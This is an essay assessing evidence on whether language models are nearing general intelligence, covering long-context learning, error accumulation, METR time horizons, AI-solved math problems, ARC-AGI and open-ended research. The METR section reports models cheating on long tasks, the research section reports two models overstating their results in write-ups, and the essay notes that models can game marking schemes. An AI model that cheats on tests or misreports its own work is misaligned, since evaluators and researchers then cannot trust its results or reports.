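Splitting a long text into parts works best when each part makes sense on its own. To find two statements in a long contract that contradict each other, a model might have to compare every part with every other, and 100 parts make 4,950 pairs. It can often avoid this by extracting a short list of claims from each part and comparing the lists, but it must then know in advance what kind of detail to extract.

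All three methods reduce the need for a longer window, but they rely more on the model to judge what to keep and where to look. They fit the moderate version of the optimists' case better than the strong one.

### Can context replace learning?

A model can learn a substantial amount from its context. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro teaching materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The materials included a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

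Seth Aycock and colleagues later examined what models learn from such a book, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). Almost all the benefit came from the translated example sentences, and very little from the grammatical explanations. A small translation model did about as well when they trained it on the examples by updating its parameters. For a task like this, context can replace training. But the models learned by imitating examples and made little use of rules that a human student would rely on.

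Reading a context does not change the model's parameters, so whatever the model learned from the text is lost when the context ends unless someone saves the text. Someone who saves it can give it to thousands of copies of the model at once, which no human expert can do with experience. Each copy still has to process the text, or load its stored keys and values, and then attend to it for every token it writes.

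People disagree partly about what the term "continual learning" means. Epoch AI counts any lasting ability to act on new information, whatever the mechanism, while Sutton and Javed require changes to the weights. Someone who only wants a model that does its job better in March than in January has no reason to care which mechanism is responsible, so it is more useful to compare what each mechanism can hold and how well it works.

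Updating the parameters takes far less storage than keeping tokens in a cache. A token carries at most about 17 bits of information. Li cites 2 bits per parameter as the low end for factual knowledge, and at that rate 17 bits take up about nine parameters, or 18 bytes. The Llama model's cache uses 328,000 bytes per token, roughly 18,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of parameters, because a network usually has to see a fact many times in training before it stores it reliably, whereas a model can use a fact in its context after reading it once. Still, keeping years of experience in a cache looks very wasteful.

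Updated parameters also affect everything the model does. A model that relies on a long context has to find the relevant episode among thousands and work out how it applies each time. A model with the experience in its parameters wouldn't have to, just as an experienced editor doesn't look up old notes before each cut.

Context has advantages too. Adding to it can't damage what the model already knows, while such damage remains the main difficulty with updating a network on new examples. People can also read, correct or delete what is in the context. Facts in context are sometimes easier to combine than facts learned in training, as Greenblatt's test with tables in the prompt suggested.

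The optimists' fourth premise is therefore plausible for days or weeks of well-documented work, but much less certain for months of ordinary experience. A linguist had already organised the Kalamang materials for a reader, whereas months of screen recordings would be mostly irrelevant and in no useful order.

A model can also learn the wrong things from its context. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Models sometimes go off course and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. In ordinary use, they can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a conversation, and users then find it easier to start a new one.

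### Do small errors doom long runs?

LeCun argued in a 2023 debate that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. If each step has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that it is still correct after n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps leave a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The arithmetic is right, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects an error.

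A model that makes mistakes at 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task if any mistake ruins the task and mistakes are equally likely at every step. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. Errors may also be concentrated in certain tasks. If half of all tasks cause no errors and the other half cause errors at 2% of steps, the average is still 1%, but the model completes 57% of the 100-step tasks. And if a "step" means a token, most steps can't ruin an answer, because many different words would do equally well.

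Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around. For a model with accuracy p at each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Under the formula behind LeCun's prediction of failure, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the run, even when accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. A model that seems to have nearly stopped improving on short questions may therefore still be improving rapidly on long tasks.

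The researchers then tested how long models stay accurate when they don't have to plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped many common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning tokens, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

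Larger models lasted longer, even though the prompt supplied all the facts and the plan. Stored patterns could contribute little to this task, so the result is further evidence against the claim that extra parameters only add stored patterns.

The error rate also rose from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained a chosen share of mistakes. With a completely correct history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and think it may come from the same tendency to continue patterns that lets models learn from examples.

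For these models, LeCun's formula underestimated the error rate after a first mistake, because one error made others more likely. Making the models larger didn't help, and asking them to check their answers didn't completely fix the problem. Removing old turns from the context did help, so compaction may sometimes improve a run by discarding the record of earlier mistakes along with the details.

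Reasoning solved the problem in this experiment. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. The researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for getting the task right, weakens its tendency to continue whatever came before.

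Reasoning also let models do more in one go. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers in a single turn. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80% of the time were:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
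| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is calculated from the formula for H, assuming a constant error rate. The task is artificial, and adding numbers is easier than most long work because a model can add them in any order and in groups. But the models are from 2025, and the best of them already had an error rate per step of about a hundredth of the 1% in LeCun's example.

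In other experiments, small random errors do accumulate much as the formula predicts. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, *A model of errors in transformers* reports this for a task in which models had to pick numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two that were next to each other. The formula can therefore describe a model that works through a list without checking its work, but it doesn't set a limit on models that do check.

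### A million steps without a mistake

Software can also correct a model's errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't use long reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were usually signs of confused reasoning. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones.

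If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that it wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power 1,048,575:

| Lead required | Each answer wrong 1% of the time | Each answer wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
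| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

With one or two extra votes, a task that was certain to fail becomes almost certain to succeed. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a few more votes per step. But the steps have to be small. If each call covered 10,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move, the calls would rarely agree on a complete answer, and the cost would be about 22,000 times as high. This may explain why voting barely increased the length of the sums that models could complete in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where the models voted on finished totals.

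Voting also requires that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment shows that language models can complete a very long task despite the risk of accumulating errors, but not that they can complete long tasks in general. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a short description of the disks held everything the model needed to know about earlier steps. The run therefore needed many tokens but almost no context. In contrast, someone debugging a complicated program has to remember what they have already tried, and voting on the next small step won't reveal that the whole plan is wrong.

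### How long a task models can finish

METR tests models on tasks closer to real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

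Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
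| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 match those that 虎嗅网 gave for GPT-6 Astra, probably by mistake. METR published a newer assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assessment found recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is still doubling every 3.6 months.

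These data allow another test of LeCun's formula. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. In the table it is between a tenth and a quarter, so success falls off more gradually with length than the formula predicts. METR gives a likely reason, which is that success depends more on whether the model can do a particular task at all than on chance at each step. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

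The trend is also hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate. Metavert puts the best models' horizon at about four minutes in early 2024. By April 2026 it had reached 17.4 hours, a 260-fold increase, or about eight doublings. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 already made her prediction look much too conservative.

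The individual figures are far less certain than the trend. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Many of the human times are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November assessment are estimates too.

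In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 without changing how fast the horizons grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which the available data couldn't rule out.

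Equal proportional increases in task length aren't always equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in 2024, when models were passing through that range, may reflect this quirk of the tasks more than improvement in the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty increases more regularly with length, so this doesn't explain the growth since then.

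Cheating is a newer problem. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

The most serious doubt is whether the horizons apply outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. Faisal gives Naam's figures for 80% reliability as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because METR hadn't measured those horizons, so Naam had to estimate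 them from the models' scores on a general capability index. But the estimate alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Part of it may come from the experience people gain on the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start them with little background, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who has worked on a project for a year might need 15 minutes for a job that would take a newcomer a day. A model that matches the newcomer will then have a horizon of 15 minutes when measured against the experienced employee. In that case, the model lacks the experience that optimists hope a longer context will provide.

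## Whether the gains reach unfamiliar tasks and tasks without a checkable answer

A general intelligence has to handle problems unlike any it has seen, and work whose success nobody can quickly judge. Language models now do surprisingly well on unfamiliar problems, at least in mathematics and puzzle games. They do much worse at open-ended work such as research, although few experiments have tested this.

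### Open problems in mathematics

When a language model solves an open problem in mathematics, it has no existing solution to copy. Such results are therefore the strongest evidence against the view that language models only recombine what they have read.

Early in 2026, eleven leading mathematicians set up a test called First Proof, using ten research problems from their own work. They kept the solutions unpublished so that no model could have read them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five in the week allowed. OpenAI had first counted six. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

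On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, again from an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but such rates depend as much on the choice of problems as on the model.

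OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. For ten earlier results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each.

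Those figures leave out the failures. If a failed attempt used as much computation as a successful one, each result in the October release really took

(4,000 / 372) × 3 ≈ 32 hours

and cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. Even the upper figure is a small price for progress on an open problem.

These token budgets are modest. AISI's experiment allowed up to 10 million tokens for a contest-style problem with a known answer. Leech and colleagues note that three hours of computation rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that produced an earlier result. The October release is therefore better evidence of what training can achieve than of what a very large token budget adds.

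One exception is the most famous result in the release, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth on either side. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis gives about 10¹². OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the proof probably took far more than three hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the full hypothesis, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

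It is harder to judge whether such proofs contain new ideas. The October paper on the zeta function includes a new sieve (a technique for filtering numbers), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A sceptic could call that recombination. But the number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis.

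Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the corresponding fact for whole numbers since 1970. To extend it to fractions, they had hoped to define the whole numbers among the fractions with a particular kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not need that definition.

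Brute force doesn't explain most of the results either. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying enormous numbers of cases.

Human mathematicians also build their proofs from existing definitions and techniques. If "recombination" includes proofs that specialists failed to find for decades, being limited to recombination is not much of a limit. Yuan Cao claims that a trained model can't produce truly new ideas on its own. This could still be right, but only if a "truly new idea" means more than a new method of proof, and the claim is then much weaker than the sceptics' original criticism. A truly new idea might, for example, have to be a concept that reorganises a whole field.

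### Checked proofs and understanding

Many of these results come with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong proof won't pass, however convincing it sounds, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as moving trust from the model to the kernel.

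A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the theorem, since a model could otherwise prove something easier under the same name. For the October result on the zeta function, this is quick to check because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition.

By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches. It had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

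Requiring a Lean proof can also make a model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's benchmark has 68 open problems with formal statements and a default budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI warns that formalising a breakthrough is practically a separate project, so a model might find a correct argument and still fail. OpenAI reports that, for its ten earlier results, the model found the arguments first and then wrote the Lean proofs. The checker confirmed the proofs but apparently didn't guide the search for the arguments, so the model had to judge which ideas were working without its feedback.

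In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, argues that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for what they have to invent while trying to solve it. For example, 19th-century attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed but helped to create algebraic number theory. A long proof that nobody has absorbed shows that a statement is true, but people may not yet understand why.

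The declaration points to parts of a mathematician's work that Lean can't check, such as deciding which questions and definitions are worthwhile. But it is about what mathematics gains from AI, so it isn't evidence that the models lack intelligence. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and will fund workshops to help people understand the major results.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Even when a problem is unsolved, a model has read a great deal about the surrounding subject. The ARC-AGI tests largely remove that advantage. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, built from basic ideas such as objects and counting.

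Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to test whether a system could learn new rules from very few examples, in line with his definition of intelligence. The second version keeps the format but has harder puzzles. Both measure what the *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calls "passive fluid intelligence", because the test-taker gets all the information at once.

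The winning competition score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, ran his system offline on hidden puzzles.

But these puzzles don't necessarily require a large model. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card and reached 44% on the first version, but only 7% on the second. This network updates its parameters on the test puzzles' own examples, which is closer to what Sutton means by learning than reading a longer context is. A network that has seen only coloured grids isn't generally intelligent, so a good score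 on such puzzles can't by itself show that a language model is.

In the third version, launched in March 2026, each puzzle is a turn-based game. The player must learn what each action does, build a model of the rules, infer the goal from rare signs of success, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many actions players need, because a player who tries everything will eventually find a solution.

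GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did very badly at these games, which puzzled its developers because it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled when the software kept its reasoning between moves and used compaction. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official software.

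ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative also preserves its reasoning and compacts long histories:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
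| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, increasing Astra's effort from medium to maximum raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost of the test by almost half. Astra reasoned more about each move but finished the games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls to the model. This is an exception to the pattern in which each additional point costs more than the last.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect result to the surrounding software, or "harness". That is misleading, because the software preserved what the model had worked out and didn't supply any game's rules. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle. But Astra could write notes in the standard version, so its lower score there suggests that it is poor at choosing what to write down.

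Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with notes only, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard software, at 81.2%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much cheaper system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The system runs a compressed open model that learns about each game only through its context and its own files. The model tries a short series of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. This favours the moderate version of the optimists' case.

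ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. So a language model developed something like Marcus's explicit symbols and LeCun's world model without a separate component for either. But the games are small and turn-based, so this doesn't show that the approach would work in a kitchen or on a busy road.

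A high score is also weaker evidence of general learning once a test's format is well known. Some of the games are public, so developers can build similar ones to train their models on. A model might then become very good at learning new games of this type without getting better at learning other things. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

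### Easy questions that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from Google, instead looks for weaknesses with 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can do.

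The drop may not mean the models got most of their right answers by luck. Someone who slips at random on 3% of questions would also answer five in a row correctly only 86% of the time. But for an employer who needs a task done correctly every day, occasional slips are a problem whatever causes them.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. This is plausibly the same problem as with missing facts. If the network's representation of an image has lost the position of a line, more reasoning can't recover it. The percentage exaggerates how common visual mistakes are in everyday use because the researchers built the exam from questions that models had failed. Still, the result gives some support to LeCun's view that skill with text doesn't ensure a grasp of the physical world, and it fits poorly with the claim that models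 fail only because they run out of tokens.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI. Researchers had recently found a good one, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the researchers' method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the researchers' method and still didn't fully solve the task.

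This task has a checker of sorts, because an experiment measures how well a training method works. But experiments are slow and expensive, and a disappointing result doesn't show where to look for a better idea. In mathematics, a model can often test a step by reasoning alone. That may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous conjecture but did so badly on this task.

Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which may be a more serious problem than the low scores. Researchers decide what to try next based on what they think they have found, so a model that misjudges its own experiments will waste later experiments, and a larger budget will let it go further in the wrong direction.

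Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This suggests that the more likely obstacle was research judgement, not engineering. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approaches, though they were also the people most likely to notice a flaw.

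### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect how soon AI affects society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

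Such a gap is likely because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and developers can produce rewards most easily where a program can check the answer. The same checker can also pick out a good attempt from many when people use the model. Open-ended work lacks both advantages. AISI's results fit this pattern, since using far more tokens improved scores in mathematics and computer work but made almost no difference to medical advice.

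Models can improve at open-ended tasks even as the gap between their scores on checkable and open-ended tasks grows. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 45% on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 20 points to 50, but the open-ended score has more than doubled. Researchers know much less about progress on open-ended tasks because people have to judge the results, which makes the experiments slow and small.

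The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* makes this argument about the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model's three-person core team used general reinforcement learning and test-time compute methods instead of special mathematical tools, and the model wrote proofs, which are much harder to mark than numerical answers. The First Proof and October results extend this to proofs that only specialists could judge when they first appeared. A few years ago, many people would have considered writing such proofs open-ended work.

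This shows that models can succeed at tasks that are hard to check. However, a proof is right or wrong even if it takes a specialist weeks to find out, and specialists nearly always agree in the end. They reach no such agreement about whether a research programme is promising or a novel is good, and the evidence may take years to arrive. Developers can write detailed marking schemes for this kind of work and use them to train models, but a model may then learn to score well on the scheme without doing better work.

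Language models can solve problems whose solutions appear nowhere in their training text, and can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while they play it. Sceptics who say the models just replay stored patterns can explain both abilities only by stretching the word "pattern" to include most of what people call thinking. Marcus's narrower prediction, that progress would be slower on work nobody can check automatically, has held up much better.

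Mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 are unusually favourable cases because the rules are exact, success is unambiguous, and the model can find out everything it needs by thinking or by making a move. Epoch AI's models failed even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments available, so a shortage of computation doesn't adequately explain their failure. To reach general intelligence, models will have to get better at choosing what to try and at recognising when it hasn't worked, and nobody has yet shown that larger token budgets improve these abilities.

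## Which measurements would decide between the views

High scores, late products and surveys can't settle the question, though both sides often argue from them. A high score shows that a model did well on particular tasks in a particular setup, and it may depend on fewer tasks than people realise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even by accident. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it maintained that position when GPT-6 Astra achieved one.

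A company may release a model late because it costs too much to run or fails a safety test, so delays are weak evidence about whether progress has stalled. Surveys record researchers' beliefs, which are only as reliable as the experiments they are based on.

Five experiments would be more informative, because the two views predict different results.

| Experiment | What optimists would expect | What sceptics would expect |
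|---|---|---|
| Vary only the number of parameters, with a small token budget | Larger models solve more unfamiliar problems | Larger models recall more facts but solve no more unfamiliar problems |
| Give one model a thousand times more tokens, without feedback, and mark only its final answer | Accuracy keeps rising, and for longer in stronger models | Accuracy soon levels off or falls |
| Put models and people in environments made after the models' training | Models learn about as quickly as people, from context alone | People learn faster, and extra tokens don't close the gap |
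| Teach the same skill through context and through training | Context works about as well, even over months | Only training produces lasting skill that transfers |
| Have experts mark open-ended work at equal cost, without knowing who did it | Models keep improving up to the budget a person would need | Models stop improving well before that |

No critic holds every position in the right-hand column. The prediction about parameters comes from the "branches" claim. Sutton cares most about context and training, and Marcus about open-ended work. A moderate optimist could also accept that context won't replace training.

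### Larger models with few tokens

Ideally, a developer would train several models on the same text with the same method and number of layers, changing only the width of the layers. Researchers would then give each model new problems, allow it perhaps 500 tokens per problem, and tell it the limit. They would count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

When a token limit cuts off a model's answers, its reasoning ability can appear to collapse. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models a limit of 512 tokens for each school mathematics problem. With reasoning switched on, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.9%, while the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models scored only 15.5% and 18.4%. With reasoning switched off, the models wrote short solutions, and all three scored between 93% and 96%.

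The larger models did badly because they reasoned at greater length and ran out of tokens. The 27-billion model finished 0.7% of its answers, compared with 37.4% for the 8-billion model. When the 8-billion model finished, it was right 99.0% of the time, and when it didn't, a program could still extract a right answer 31.8% of the time. Together these account for its score:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% ≈ 56.9%

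The 8-billion model is also from an older generation than the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect when it cut off six models' reasoning at various lengths. Models that normally reasoned briefly lost the least accuracy, and the normal length of a model's reasoning predicted the loss better than its accuracy without a limit did.

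Other results favour the optimists. On the easier tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5-nano scored 52% with minimal reasoning and 96% with a lot of reasoning, while GPT-5 and o3 scored about 97% however much they reasoned. If models of every size lost their ability without reasoning tokens, GPT-5 and o3 should also have scored lower when they reasoned less. However, OpenAI doesn't publish these models' sizes, so the stronger models' advantage may come from better training rather than size.

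The running-total task is closer to the ideal experiment because it compares models from the same family. Sinha and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, and they couldn't reproduce that benefit by combining answers from several runs of a smaller model. But they tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a reliable scaling law.

### A thousand times more tokens

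In this experiment, one model would answer the same questions under different token limits, such as 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. Greenblatt's objection to Ord showed that each limit should be tested with its own runs rather than by cutting longer runs short. In a July 2026 comparison of scoring methods, METR recommends telling both models and people their budget and how they will be scored. The model would get no hints about whether it was right and would submit one answer to each question.

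The experiment also needs a lot of questions, because when a model scores near 50% on a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves the score by about 5 points.

Nobody has yet published exactly this experiment with leading models. McFadyen and colleagues ran a similar one, but their main results count a problem as solved if any submission is correct. Even with this lenient scoring, five of the six models had levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam by the 5-million-token limit when they got no feedback. AISI lists as an open question whether more computation reliably helps when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

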